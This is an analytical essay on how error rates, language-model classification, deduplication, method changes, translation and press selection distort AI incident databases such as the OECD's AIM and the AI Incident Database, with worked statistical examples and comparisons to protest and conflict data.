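Even a fairly accurate coder can badly distort the share of incidents in a rare category. Sensitivity is the proportion of true cases that the coder puts in the category, and specificity is the proportion of other incidents that the coder leaves out. If the true share is p, then

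observed share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The first term covers the true cases that the coder finds, and the second covers the incidents that the coder adds by mistake.

Suppose a category truly covers 3% of 1,000 incidents, and a model has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95. On average, the model finds 25.5 of the 30 true cases and wrongly adds 48.5 of the other 970 incidents. The observed share is 7.4%, more than twice the true share, and about two thirds of the incidents the model puts in the category don't belong there. If the true share doubles to 6%, the observed share rises to only 9.8%, an increase of about a third.

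With these error rates, a true share of 25% appears as exactly 25%, because the model wrongly adds as many incidents as it misses. It overestimates shares below 25% and underestimates those above.

If the error rates stay constant, the observed share moves in the same direction as the true share. This supports some of the tracker's claims about large categories. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Its earlier page, *Risk Classification Overview*, attributes 35% of all incidents to malicious actors but 57% of those from 2025. With the error rates in the example, the true figures would be 37.5% and 65%, so coding errors would have made the difference look smaller than it was.

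But error rates can change, particularly when researchers switch models or prompts. If specificity rises from 0.95 to 0.97, a category whose true share stays at 3% appears to shrink from 7.4% to 5.5%.

Something similar has probably happened to the tracker's EU AI Act labels. The earlier page put 3% of incidents at unacceptable risk and 35% at high risk, while the MIT AI Risk Initiative now gives 5% and 26%. The database also grew from roughly 1,200 incidents to 1,600, if the current page covers all those on the tracker's front page. These figures imply about 420 high-risk incidents before and 416 now. Unless almost none of the 400 new incidents were high-risk, some of the old labels must have changed. Neither page explains why, but the most likely reason is a new model or prompt. A reader comparing the two pages could easily conclude that prohibited uses of AI had become more common.

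### Correcting a share with human labels

Researchers can correct a share without having people label every incident. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen rearranged the formula above to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.074 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.024 / 0.80 = 3%. Researchers estimate sensitivity and specificity by comparing the model's labels with human labels on a random sample of incidents.

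Correcting the share of a rare category requires a very precise estimate of specificity. If the true specificity is 0.95, a sample estimate of 0.93 gives a corrected share of 0.5%, while an estimate of 0.97 gives 5.4%. Estimating a specificity of 0.95 to within two percentage points takes more than 450 incidents that don't belong to the category.

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the model's share of incidents in a category without separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Researchers take the model's share for all incidents and add the human share minus the model's share in a random sample. Suppose the model puts 7.4% of the tracker's 1,600 incidents in a category, and in a random sample of 300, it puts 22 incidents there and people put 9. The difference is −13 in 300, or −4.3 percentage points, so the corrected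 share is 3.1%.

This works better for common categories than for rare ones. If 14 of the model's 22 cases are false and it misses one true case, the corrected share has a margin of error of about 2.2 points. The human labels alone would give 9 in 300, or 3%, with a margin of 1.7 points, so adding the model's labels makes the estimate less precise. A later version of the method gives poor labels less weight and would reduce the margin to about 1.5 points. For a category that covers half of all incidents, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would reduce the margin by more than a third, even with the basic method.

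For rare categories, having people check the likely cases is more efficient. Design-based supervised learning, which Naoki Egami and colleagues proposed in 2023, allows this if researchers know each incident's probability of entering the sample. People could check all 118 incidents that the model put in the category and a random tenth of the other 1,482. If they confirmed 41 of the 118 and found one missed case in the random tenth, the corrected total would be 51 incidents, or 3.2%. The missed case counts as ten because it had a one in ten chance of selection. This method takes about 266 human labels, and the estimate would typically have a margin of error of about one percentage point. Researchers can also use the corrected labels in a regression, for example to test whether severity changes over time.

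All three methods treat the human labels as correct. When experts disagree as much as MIT's reviewers did on severity, the corrected share only estimates what those particular experts would have found if they had labelled everything. The methods also can't correct errors in the articles, such as the early reports that nobody was driving in the Spring crash.

Rogan and Gladen's formula also assumes that the error rates in the human-labelled sample apply to all the incidents. Those rates may change when the mix of incidents changes, as it did between 2021 and 2025, or when a new model replaces the old one. Researchers would need human labels from every period to correct a trend.

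A study of security risks shows that results can depend heavily on where the human labels come from. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, had three language models sort 6,639 records into 20 categories or mark them as out of scope, then used human checks to correct the counts. The share of records assigned to a category that belonged there ranged from 13% to 93%, so the raw counts badly needed correcting.

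But all 323 of the dedicated checks on that share used records of software vulnerabilities, not the 342 records from AIAAIC, which read like news summaries. For 16 of the 20 categories, Lambros and Wilson also had no direct measure of how many AIAAIC cases the models had missed, and started by assuming that the models found about 1% of all such cases. At that rate, each case found stands for about a hundred, so the corrected counts for the AIAAIC records depend heavily on the assumption.

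## The OECD monitor: turning world news into incident counts

MIT's tracker labels incidents that human editors have already selected. In the OECD's monitor (AIM), language models also identify which stories describe incidents and group those about the same one. A labeling mistake in MIT's tracker puts an incident in the wrong category, while a mistake in AIM can add an incident that never happened, count one twice or leave one out.

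### From the news feed to an entry

The stories come from Event Registry, a commercial service that monitors world news. According to the OECD, it processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". AIM receives only the events that Event Registry has tagged with an AI concept, such as "machine learning", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition". A story about a benefits agency's "risk scores" might get no such tag and so never reach AIM. The number of events AIM receives also depends on which outlets and languages Event Registry covers and on the words reporters use. If reporters start to describe ordinary software as AI, AIM has more events to screen.

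OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. A larger model, GPT-4o, classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. Suppose each model recognised 90% of real incidents and wrongly passed 10% of irrelevant events. If their mistakes were independent, 81% of real incidents and 1% of irrelevant events would get past both. But two models from the same company that read the same summary probably share many mistakes, so the pair should lose fewer real incidents and let in more irrelevant events than in this example.

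The models next classify the individual articles, and the event gets the most common label. In the OECD's example, an event first labeled an incident becomes a hazard because two of its three articles are about a hazard. This keeps one odd article from determining the label, but it doesn't protect against a mistake that many articles copy from one source, as in the Spring crash.

AIM reclassifies an event as unrelated if none of its articles qualifies, so an irrelevant event seems more likely to be kept if it is widely covered. Suppose the models wrongly accept 5% of articles about irrelevant events, and one accepted article is enough to keep an event. If the mistakes were independent, an event with one article would be kept 5% of the time and an event with twenty articles 64% of the time. Articles about the same event resemble each other, so the real difference is probably smaller.

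A third OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and chooses the country, type of harm and other labels. AIM gives it three articles from different outlets, selected by each outlet's ranking in its own country. This keeps large countries' newspapers from dominating the selection, but a local paper with better information may not be among the three. The model writes the summary and labels when AIM adds the entry, which probably explains why the entry on the Katy crash was still out of date months later.

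The last step is meant to remove duplicates. AIM converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then uses cosine similarity to find the ten existing entries closest to it. Then o3-mini decides whether any of the ten belongs with the new event. Two crashes involving the same model of car can end up in one entry because their summaries are similar. A crash and the lawsuit that follows can also be listed separately if their summaries differ enough. When there are hundreds of similar entries, as with celebrity deepfakes, the right match may not be among the ten.

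### After four days

AIM collects articles about an event for only four days. The OECD warns that articles published later "are likely to be misclassified as a separate event". The search for similar entries should catch some of these, but evidently not all. Mengesha and colleagues point out that coverage of an incident often continues for months or years, as reporters move from the first reports to analysis and trend stories. They think the four-day limit has a real effect on AIM's counts.

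It also affects dates. The front page of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) has an entry for 2 December 2026 about Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, which the company had agreed to in 2025. The news was apparently that the books included work by a Croatian author. AIM dated an entry about the April 2025 Florida State University shooting to 6 April 2026, because lawyers for the victims had announced plans to sue over the gunman's use of ChatGPT. A chart by year that uses these dates puts both harms in 2026.

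Late stories can create a false upward trend as well as duplicates. Suppose 100 new incidents occur every year, each followed by a lawsuit the next year and a settlement the year after, and AIM records the lawsuit and the settlement as separate entries. AIM would then have 100 entries in the first year, 200 in the second, and 300 in the third and every year after, although the number of new incidents never changed. Real incidents vary much more, but harms that began recently and lead to long court cases, such as those involving chatbots, are especially likely to produce such a rise.

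### Studies, warnings and a rescued pilot

Some entries don't describe a particular event. In July 2026, AIM added the OECD's *Survey Highlights Road Safety Risks from Misuse of AI Driver-Assistance Systems* (2026), based on a survey of more than 1,000 transport specialists. AIM recorded it as one AI incident and listed the harms as death and injury. The machine-written explanation mentions "at least one fatal accident". If AIM already had an entry for that accident, it now counts the same death twice, and if the survey referred to several accidents, AIM counts them as one.

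Such entries are common. The front page of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* on 8 April 2026 began with sixteen entries from the previous three days, eleven of them labelled as incidents:

| What the entry describes | Entries labelled as incidents |
|---|---|
| One event or one legal dispute | a combat drone's crash in a test; a scam using an actress's cloned voice; a lawsuit against Apple over training data; the planned lawsuit over the Florida shooting |
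| A pattern or several events | a study of people who use the chatbot Replika; a Chinese warning about scams and data theft; a rise in deepfake investment scams; a closed investigation into several minor Tesla collisions; a Goldman Sachs estimate of lost jobs |
| AI that helped someone | the CIA's rescue of a pilot in Iran; a series of drug arrests in Istanbul |

Only four of the eleven entries are what most readers would picture as an AI incident. The two in the last row are clear mistakes. AIM's stated reason for counting the rescue as an incident is that the AI system prevented harm to the pilot. Eleven entries from a few days can't establish an error rate, but they make it hard to believe that such cases are rare.

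One of the five hazards was India's approval of a project to develop search-and-rescue drones. According to AIM's explanation, no harm had occurred, but the drones could cause harm if they malfunctioned or someone misused them. That is true of almost any AI system, so a model that applies the OECD's definition of a hazard literally can classify almost any announcement of a new system as a hazard. When Mengesha and colleagues checked, AIM had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so hazards made up 37% of the database.

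Composite stories and duplicates can also change a trend. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed composite stories and duplicates, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The count still rose, but the increase was threefold instead of almost tenfold and was based on only four cases. Allmendinger and colleagues likewise screened AIM's entries for actual harm and merged duplicates before counting.

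Mengesha and colleagues nevertheless consider AIM useful. They argue that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so many harms go unreported. This is plausible for harmful chatbot conversations, since very few of them reach the press. It is less convincing for harms that reporters rarely miss, such as fatal crashes in which police suspect a self-driving system. If the press covers nearly all of those, a few duplicates and false reports can push AIM's count above the true number.

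### How many entries are false?

The OECD says that AIM analyses about 1,000 AI-related events a day and identifies about 10 incidents or hazards from them, but elsewhere the same page gives an average of 30 a day. The database's actual growth falls between the two. It went from about 14,245 entries on 8 April 2026 to about 19,565 on 2 December, or roughly 22 a day, though this includes any changes to older entries. The figure of 10 may be older, since *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* reports that AIM added about 330 incident reports a month in 2025, or 11 a day.

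Nearly all of the 1,000 events are irrelevant, so, as with any rare category, even a low error rate can produce many false entries. If 1% of the irrelevant events got through, AIM would gain about 10 false entries a day. This 1% is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Irrelevant events that get through | False entries a day | Share if AIM adds 10 a day | Share if it adds 22 | Share if it adds 30 |
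|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 100% | 45% | 33% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 50% | 23% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 10% | 5% | 3% |

The top row shows that if AIM really adds only 10 entries a day, its error rate must be below 1%, since some entries are clearly real. If it adds 22 a day, it would have to reject about 99.9% of irrelevant events to keep the false share at 5%. If it now screens more than 1,000 events a day, the number of false entries rises in proportion at the same error rate.

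The OECD doesn't appear to have published error rates for the current method, but its *Event Registry data* gives some for the method AIM used before November 2024. The old detector had a precision of 89%, meaning that 89% of the examples it labelled as incidents were incidents, and a recall, or sensitivity, of 90%. Its precision on the daily feed was probably lower, because the test set contained 245 incidents and only 94 other examples, whereas irrelevant events vastly outnumber incidents in the feed.

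The published figures imply that the detector found about 220 of the 245 incidents. For 89% precision, it must also have wrongly accepted about 27 of the 94 non-incidents, or 29%. If the test had included ten non-incidents for every incident, the same error rate would have produced about 710 false detections and lowered precision to about 24%. However, the developers had chosen non-incidents that resembled incidents, and the detector would have rejected ordinary AI news, such as a product launch, much more easily. Its precision on the real feed could therefore have been higher or lower than 89%.

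The old labels were less accurate than the detection. The model chose the right level of severity for 76% of incidents and the right type of harm for 57%. If the test was representative, comparisons of harm types made with AIM before November 2024 relied on labels that were wrong about 43% of the time.

Measuring the current false share would not take much work. Two people could read the articles behind 300 randomly chosen entries and decide whether each one meets the OECD's definitions. If they found that 30% did not, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. Finding out how many incidents AIM misses would be harder. If it misses five among the roughly 980 events it rejects each day, someone would have to read about 1,000 rejected events to find five missed incidents. Outsiders can't easily do this, because AIM displays only the events it accepts. According to Mengesha and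 colleagues, it doesn't allow bulk downloads even of those, only up to 100 search results at a time.

### The change of method in November 2024

Before November 2024, the detector searched individual sentences for a pair of names, such as "Tesla" and "Autopilot", and estimated whether each sentence described an AI incident involving both. A second model then read that sentence and the next two to classify the severity and type of harm. The current models read an event summary and whole articles, so they can use information several paragraphs apart.

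The definition also changed. The old one covered an "unexpected or unintended event" involving AI that led to harm, potential harm or a departure from expected performance. A chatbot's harmless malfunction could count under that definition, but it would not be an incident under the new one. A deepfake scam fits the new definition better because the scammer intends the result. The counts before and after the change would therefore measure somewhat different things even if the detectors were perfect.

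Before the change, AIM marked 25% of its entries as "future threats", according to data downloaded in August 2024 for *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025). Hazards, the nearest equivalent, made up 37% when Mengesha and colleagues counted them in 2026. The difference may come from officials and experts issuing more warnings, or from the new models classifying more ordinary AI news as hazards, but the two percentages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

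The OECD is relabelling the older entries with the new method to make the series consistent. Until it finishes, the older part of a chart can mix old and new labels, and two people who download data for the same years at different times can get different totals.

Finishing the relabelling may not solve the problem either. The OECD describes it as covering the incidents and hazards that AIM had already collected. If so, it can remove false entries but can't add incidents that the old detector missed. Suppose 300 real incidents appear in the news every month, both before and after the change. The old method finds 200 of them and adds 100 false entries, while the new method finds 270 and adds 30, so both count 300 a month. When the OECD relabels the old entries, the new method keeps 180 of the 200 real ones and 10 of the 100 false ones. The older monthly count falls to 190, and the chart then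 shows a 58% rise even though the number of real incidents in the news stayed the same.

Relabelling makes the entries in this example more accurate but the trend less accurate. To avoid this, the OECD would have to run the new method on all the AI-related news from the earlier years, including the events that the old detector rejected. It would take less work to run both methods on the same few months of news and publish the difference, so that researchers could estimate how much of a rise in incidents came from the change in method.

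Charts that span November 2024 rarely mention that AIM changed its method then. Ground News' *AI Content 'Incidents' Skyrocket* describes a chart of AIM's data in which monthly "content incidents" rise from about 50 in early 2020 to over 200 in early 2024 and nearly 500 in January 2026. The first part of the rise came before the change, so the change alone can't explain the whole increase, although relabelling may have altered the early figures. The later rise, from over 200 to nearly 500, spans the change, and its true size is unknown.

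There may have been smaller breaks since. By December 2026, some of AIM's explanations included a category called "Beneficial Use", for AI that counters a harm instead of causing it. This category doesn't appear in the OECD's description of the method or in the explanations for the April entries above, including those for the rescued pilot and the drug arrests. The OECD probably added it to the models' instructions to prevent such mistakes. That would improve the classification but also lower the count from some unpublished date onwards.

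### Shares of coverage

In its 2023 post announcing AIM, the OECD wrote that "AI incidents are increasing rapidly worldwide", although it based this on reports of incidents and called the incidents reported in the media the tip of the iceberg. The OECD is now more careful on AIM's front page, where it says that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have gone down as a share of all AI news. Between April and December 2026, it also changed the description at the top of that page from a monitor "of incidents and hazards from public sources" to a "media discourse monitor", which is more accurate.

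The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) sorts AIM's entries into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds three patterns in the themes' share of media coverage: increasing, intermittent and declining. The paper presents these as patterns in coverage, not in the frequency of harm, so the number of incidents in a theme may rise every year even while its share of coverage declines.

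This happens because shares have to add up to 100%. In a hypothetical year, AIM records 100 incidents with self-driving cars and 400 of other kinds. A few years later, it records 150 with self-driving cars and 1,350 others, most of them deepfakes. Incidents with self-driving cars have increased by half, but their share has fallen from 20% to 10%. A reader who saw only the shares might conclude that the cars had become safer. That might be true if people now used them ten times as much, but neither the shares nor the counts include how much the cars are used.

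AIM's chart can also show incidents and hazards as a percentage of all AI-related events in the news. If AI news grows from 10,000 to 30,000 events a month while incidents and hazards grow from 300 to 600, their share falls from 3% to 2%. Most of the additional news might be about share prices, product launches and data centres, which have little to do with how often AI harms anyone.

Dividing by all AI news can correct for growing interest in AI, which the raw count can't do. If that interest leads editors to run twice as many AI stories of every kind, including stories about harm, the share about harm stays the same. But this works only if coverage of harm grows at the same rate as other AI coverage. Newspapers would report a fatal robotaxi crash whether or not they were also publishing more articles about chatbots. For harms like that, the percentage can fall just because newspapers published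 more articles about other AI topics.

The amount of coverage can also change independently of the amount of harm. Ledford found that AIM's entries affecting American workers tended to concentrate in arts and entertainment, and noted that the press covered the Hollywood strikes heavily regardless of how much AI-related harm workers in that industry faced. Coverage can also shrink as a harm becomes familiar. A local newspaper may put the town's first cloned-voice scam on the front page but no longer report such scams by the fiftieth. AIM's count and its share of coverage would then both fall even as more people lost money.

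## Coding news in translation

The press covers many AI incidents outside the English-speaking world only in other languages, if at all. This can distort an incident database in three ways. The simplest is that the database has no sources in the language of the coverage. If only a local Brazilian newspaper covers a wrongful arrest after a false facial recognition match, a database without Portuguese sources misses it.

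Translation can also change the meaning of a story. German road traffic law distinguishes automated driving, in which a driver must be ready to take over, from autonomous driving, which needs no driver. A translator who writes "self-driving" for both removes a distinction that a coder may need to decide who was responsible.

Even a correct translation can mislead if countries define the same category differently. German accident statistics count people as seriously injured if they spend at least 24 hours in hospital. American police use "serious injury" for injuries such as a broken leg, however long the victim stays in hospital. A coder who rates severity from these words applies different standards to German and American reports without knowing it.

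### Which languages the databases cover

The OECD's description of AIM's method before November 2024 mentions 150,000 English articles a day and lists models that work in English. Its current description gives the same number but omits the word "English". AIM now ranks news outlets within their own countries, which suggests that some of its sources are in other languages, but the OECD doesn't list them. If AIM added languages when it changed its method, part of any later rise in recorded incidents comes from the wider search.

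AIID depends on what people send in. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it, 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions (84%). Most of them submit articles they happen to read, though some also use language models and Google Translate to cover non-English sources. AIID's coverage of a language therefore depends largely on whether one of these contributors reads it or chooses to search for sources in it. Of five entries on the front page in September 2026, three were from the United States, one from Australia and one from Switzerland. Only the Swiss entry had a non-English source.

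Neither database appears to publish a breakdown of its entries by source language. AIM gives each entry a country, but an English-language outlet can cover an event in Istanbul, so a count by country would not show the languages of the sources.

### Translating first or coding the original

Political scientists have faced this problem for longer. They use software to turn news stories into event data, which are records of who did what to whom, such as "police arrested protesters". The software can code each story in its original language or translate it into English first.

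When GDELT, a project that monitors news around the world, launched its multilingual feed in 2015, it translated news in 65 languages, which made up 98.4% of its non-English material. Its coding software relied on dictionaries with more than a million words and phrases, and GDELT considered it unworkable to translate them all into 65 languages and keep them up to date. *Creating Custom Event Data Without Dictionaries* (Halterman, Schrodt and colleagues, 2023) reports that a team of 15 Arabic-speaking students needed 750 hours to translate 9,000 phrases from an English event dictionary, or five minutes per phrase.

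But dictionaries work badly on translated text. They contain fixed phrases, and machine translation often produces wording that is literally correct but that a native speaker wouldn't choose. In GDELT's example, a German sentence about an Israeli air strike was translated with the words "objectives in Syria attacked", which its coder would not have classified as an attack. GDELT therefore generated several translations of a sentence and favoured those with wording in the coder's dictionary. This finds more events, but it can also bias the translation of an ambiguous sentence towards a category in the dictionary.

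GDELT's translations also got worse when there was more news, because the system had 15 minutes for each batch and used cruder methods to keep up. Its coding was therefore probably least accurate on the busiest news days, which are often the ones researchers most want to study. It also had its best models for only six languages.

POLECAT, a newer dataset, covers news in seven languages from more than a thousand sources, according to Scarborough's *POLECAT Documentation*. It also translates articles before coding them, using Google software, as *Measurement of event data from text* (2025) notes. Its coder is a trained language model instead of a dictionary, so odd phrasing matters less, but small differences in wording can still decide the code. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026), which uses the same categories as POLECAT, gives the example of an Algerian activist's hunger strike.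 If he announces that he will begin one, the code is a threat, but if he has staged one, it is a protest, so a translation with the wrong tense would change the code.

### Tests in Spanish and Arabic

*Keep it Local* (2024), by Osorio, Alsarra and colleagues, is the most direct comparison of the two approaches. They used sentences from UN Security Council documents, which professional translators had put into English, Spanish and Arabic. Twelve bilingual coders marked whether each sentence was relevant to political conflict or cooperation, and assigned each relevant sentence to one of four types. The paper gives the sample as 7,800 sentences in one place and 11,493 in another.

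The researchers trained some classifiers on the Spanish and Arabic texts and others on English translations of those texts made with DeepL. The table gives the best F1 score for each approach. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

| Task | Language | Coded in the original | Translated into English first | UN's own English text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant or not | Spanish | 0.917 | 0.926 | 0.939 |
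| Relevant or not | Arabic | 0.908 | 0.918 | 0.939 |
| Type of event | Spanish | 0.641 | 0.631 | 0.661 |
| Type of event | Arabic | 0.629 | 0.668 | 0.661 |

Translating first did slightly better in three of the four comparisons, probably because the English classifiers were better to begin with. The last column gives a rough idea of how much the translation itself lowered scores. For relevance, the classifiers scored one to two points lower on DeepL's English than on the UN's.

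These results probably overstate how well machine translation would handle a newspaper story about a chatbot, because the UN texts gave the tools two advantages that such a story would not. The UN drafts many of its documents in English, so DeepL was often translating a translation back into its original language. Osorio, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Devil is in the Details* that the tools had also probably seen UN texts in training.

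That later study used 11,326 UN sentences and four translation tools to compare machine translations with professional translators' versions in the same language. Classifiers often did slightly better on the machine translations. When they had to choose between the four event types and "not relevant", the best scores in Arabic were 0.680 for machine translation and 0.672 for the human version. The comparison slightly favours machine translation because it sets the best of several tools against one human version.

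The researchers attribute most of the advantage to simpler vocabulary. All the tools used fewer different words than the human translators, and in English and Arabic they also used fewer rare and specialised ones. This may be harmless if a coder only has to recognise a conflict, but an AI incident coder also needs to identify the product, the company and the kind of system, and the words for these are often rare.

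Translation may affect fine distinctions more than broad ones. *PolERo* (2026), a study of evasive answers in Romanian politics, found that adding machine-translated training data hurt categories such as "deflection" and "dodging" the most. Translating from Romanian into English also hurt results more than the reverse. The researchers think this is partly because political discourse differs between Romania and the United States, which a better translation would not change.

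### Coding without translation

Large language models can read a story in its original language, with no need for a translated dictionary. Semnani, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LEMONADE*, tested this using news reports on 39,786 protests and violent events in 20 languages. Their labels came from ACLED, a non-profit that employs about 200 regional experts to record such events. The models had to choose one of 25 event types. Some of their F1 scores, in percent, were:

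| Language | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Always choosing the most common type |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.2 | 65.0 | 31.0 |
| Spanish | 76.0 | 66.8 | 33.0 |
| Arabic | 73.8 | 65.2 | 15.8 |
| Burmese | 71.4 | 51.6 | 19.0 |
| Chinese | 85.0 | 46.4 | 89.4 |
| Korean | 85.6 | 71.8 | 98.8 |

Nearly all the Korean events were peaceful protests, so a coder who chose that label every time would have scored higher than GPT-4o. The model's high score in Korean therefore doesn't show that it reads Korean better than English. The Spanish, Arabic and Burmese results are better evidence of how well it reads other languages, because the events were more varied. GPT-4o did about as well in those languages as in English, while GPT-4o mini did much worse in Burmese.

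AIM uses both of these models, and GPT-4o mini does the first screening. If GPT-4o mini screens stories in their original languages, it may wrongly reject more incidents in some languages than in others before GPT-4o can assess them. This is only a possibility, because AIM's models choose among three labels instead of 25, and the OECD doesn't state which language the event summaries are in.

Tests in English alone can miss such losses. Semnani and colleagues also trained the Aya Expanse model to extract complete event records, including the people and groups involved. When they trained it only on the English articles, its English score fell only from 71.6 to 71.3, but its score across all 20 languages fell from 78.4 to 64.0.

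### A knife attack in Zürich

AIID's Incident 1691 has a German source. On 1 October 2024, a student stabbed three five-year-old boys in Zürich-Oerlikon. In September 2026, the Swiss news site 20 Minuten reported on the indictment before his trial. A coder could get most of the basic facts from four phrases near the start of the article:

| German article | English meaning | What a coder learns |
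|---|---|---|
| "er nutzte ChatGPT" | he used ChatGPT | an AI system was involved |
| "die Tat minutiös plante" | planned the act meticulously | the harm was intentional |
| "auf drei Buben eingestochen" | stabbed three boys | there were three victims of physical harm |
| "wegen versuchten Mordes" | for attempted murder | none of the boys died |

If a translation left out "versuchten" (attempted), a coder might record up to three deaths. The name "ChatGPT" is the same in both languages, so a translator is unlikely to lose it. References to other systems are easier to lose, especially if the article describes them only in general terms.

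The AI Incident Database's English title says that ChatGPT was "reportedly" used to plan the attack, while the German article says that the indictment "shows" the planning and then states the use of ChatGPT as fact. The editor added that qualification, but a translator can also lose one, because German reporters often mark a claim as someone else's only by changing the form of the verb. "Er habe ChatGPT genutzt" means that, according to someone else, he used ChatGPT. A translator who writes "he used ChatGPT" presents an allegation as fact.

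The title also describes the boys as "seriously injured". The opening mentions the stabbing but not how badly they were hurt, so a coder who read only the opening would have to guess the severity. "Attempted murder" is the correct translation of the charge, but the Swiss offence of *Mord* covers only especially unscrupulous killings, and other intentional killings usually fall under a different offence. A database that counted murders by legal name would therefore apply a narrower definition in Switzerland than in England.

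With either text, a coder using AIID's seven risk domains would probably choose "malicious actors" and record a human as the cause. ChatGPT's role is harder to determine. The article's opening mentions the chatbot alongside the beef the man bought to practise stabbing, but doesn't explain what he asked or what it answered, so even a perfect translation wouldn't make its role clearer. A coder might choose another domain if the chatbot encouraged him, but the case might fail AIID's test of causation if it answered only a trivial question.

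### Translation errors or missing sources?

No published study appears to measure translation error for AI incidents, so the evidence is indirect. For Spanish and Arabic, the UN tests suggest that translation lowers accuracy by a few points at most, but news stories may be harder to translate than UN documents.

Missing sources probably affect the totals more than translation errors do. Atherton's search of the local press in Kosovo was enough to add a visible cluster of incidents to AIID, although searches in countries without a recent election might find fewer. Suppose Brazilian newspapers report 100 incidents that no English-language outlet covers, AIID's contributors find 10 of them, and translation leads to the wrong label for one of the 10. The database then mislabels one incident and omits 90.

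Translation errors can distort comparisons between categories more than missed incidents do. A translation tool that regularly turns allegations into facts makes confirmed harm look more common, whereas the categories keep their relative sizes if contributors miss the same proportion of every kind of incident. But contributors probably miss some kinds more than others. Someone who searches the Spanish press for "inteligencia artificial" will find stories about chatbots but may miss one about an "algoritmo" that stopped a family's benefits.

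The answer is least certain for languages with little text online. *Measurement of event data from text* cites 2023 research that found especially large losses from translation in such languages, though translation models have improved since. Databases are also likely to have few sources in these languages.

Even researchers who check their translations often check very few. For *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026), which collects reporting on the war in Ukraine, two native speakers compared three Chinese translation models on ten articles. Ten articles may be enough to choose the best model, but they can't establish a low error rate. If none of the ten had a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

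An inexpensive test would be to translate English incident reports into another language and back, then check whether their labels change. Kulkarni, Latheef and colleagues used this round-trip method with eight languages in *Downstream Effects of Translation Scale with Language Difficulty*, though not on AI incidents. The method needs no bilingual coders, but because it starts with English text, it would miss problems such as the loss of German verb forms that mark an allegation. Finding these problems would require bilingual coders to label the original articles while other coders labelled the translations.

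## What the press leaves out: protest and conflict data checked against other records

Even if AIID's contributors searched the news in every country and language, the database would still lack the incidents that no reporter covered. To count those, researchers need a second list of the same kind of event, made by people who didn't rely on the news. Few AI harms have such a list, but protests and wars often do, because police keep files on demonstrations and armies log attacks. Social scientists have compared these records with newspapers for decades.

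### Protests in police files

Earl, Martin and colleagues (2004), in *The Use of Newspaper Data in the Study of Collective Action*, reviewed studies that compared newspaper coverage of protests with other records, most of which used police records. Newspapers covered close to half of the events in four Swiss cities and in Madison, Wisconsin, but a much smaller share in Washington and Minsk. They covered some types of event more often than others, and one study found that they had reported 78% of rallies.

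Reporters were more likely to cover a protest if it was large, violent or close to the newspaper's offices. Coverage was also more likely if counterdemonstrators or police turned up, an established organisation sponsored the event, or the protesters had loudspeakers. It rose when the subject was already in the news, for example because legislators were fighting over it. Washington has so many demonstrations that few count as news, so the low share of protests covered there may not apply to places where protest is rarer.

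Earl and colleagues point out that covering a small share of protests isn't a bias in itself. A sample of 5% of all protests would be fine if it were representative. But a newspaper that covers 78% of rallies could still mislead if the other 22% were mostly about the same cause.

Researchers can tolerate a bias more easily if it stays constant, but the evidence on whether press bias does so is mixed. National newspapers selected which Washington protests to cover in much the same way in 1982 and 1991, but the pattern in Madison's local papers changed between 1993 and 1996. Switching to local papers does not remove the bias either. In Switzerland, local papers favoured large and violent demonstrations less than national ones did, but they strongly favoured some political movements over others. An AI incident database that adds local outlets may likewise replace one bias with another.

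Reporters mostly got the basic facts of the protests right, and their main fault was leaving things out. They did better than the reporters who covered the Spring crash, probably because a reporter can watch a march in person. Earl and colleagues expect more errors when reporters depend on officials or participants with a stake in the story. Reporters covering AI failures nearly always depend on such sources.

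Police files also have gaps, and comparing them with newspaper reports works only if both use the same definition of protest. One team's list for Madison included outdoor concerts, parties and individuals handing out leaflets on their own. Treating an unreported concert as a missed protest made newspapers look more selective about protest than they were.

Researchers can also compare a few newspapers with many. For *All the Rioting That's Fit to Print*, Myers and Caniglia (2004) collected reports of civil disorders in 1968 and 1969 from newspapers across the United States. The New York Times and the Washington Post together had covered fewer than half of these disorders. They probably covered an even smaller share of all disorders, because the full list also came from the press. The two papers were more likely to cover intense disorders, and their coverage also depended on the city's distance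 and size. When Myers and Caniglia repeated earlier studies of rioting using only the events in those two papers, some of the results changed substantially.

### Mobile phones and attacks in Afghanistan

Uneven reporting misleads researchers most when the factor they are studying also affects what gets reported. Some political scientists found more violence in places with mobile phone coverage and concluded that phones help insurgents organise. But phones also help witnesses reach reporters. Suppose phones have no effect on the number of attacks, and two districts each have 100. If the press reports 60 in the district with phone coverage and 30 in the one without, a dataset based on news stories will show twice as much violence in the district with phones.

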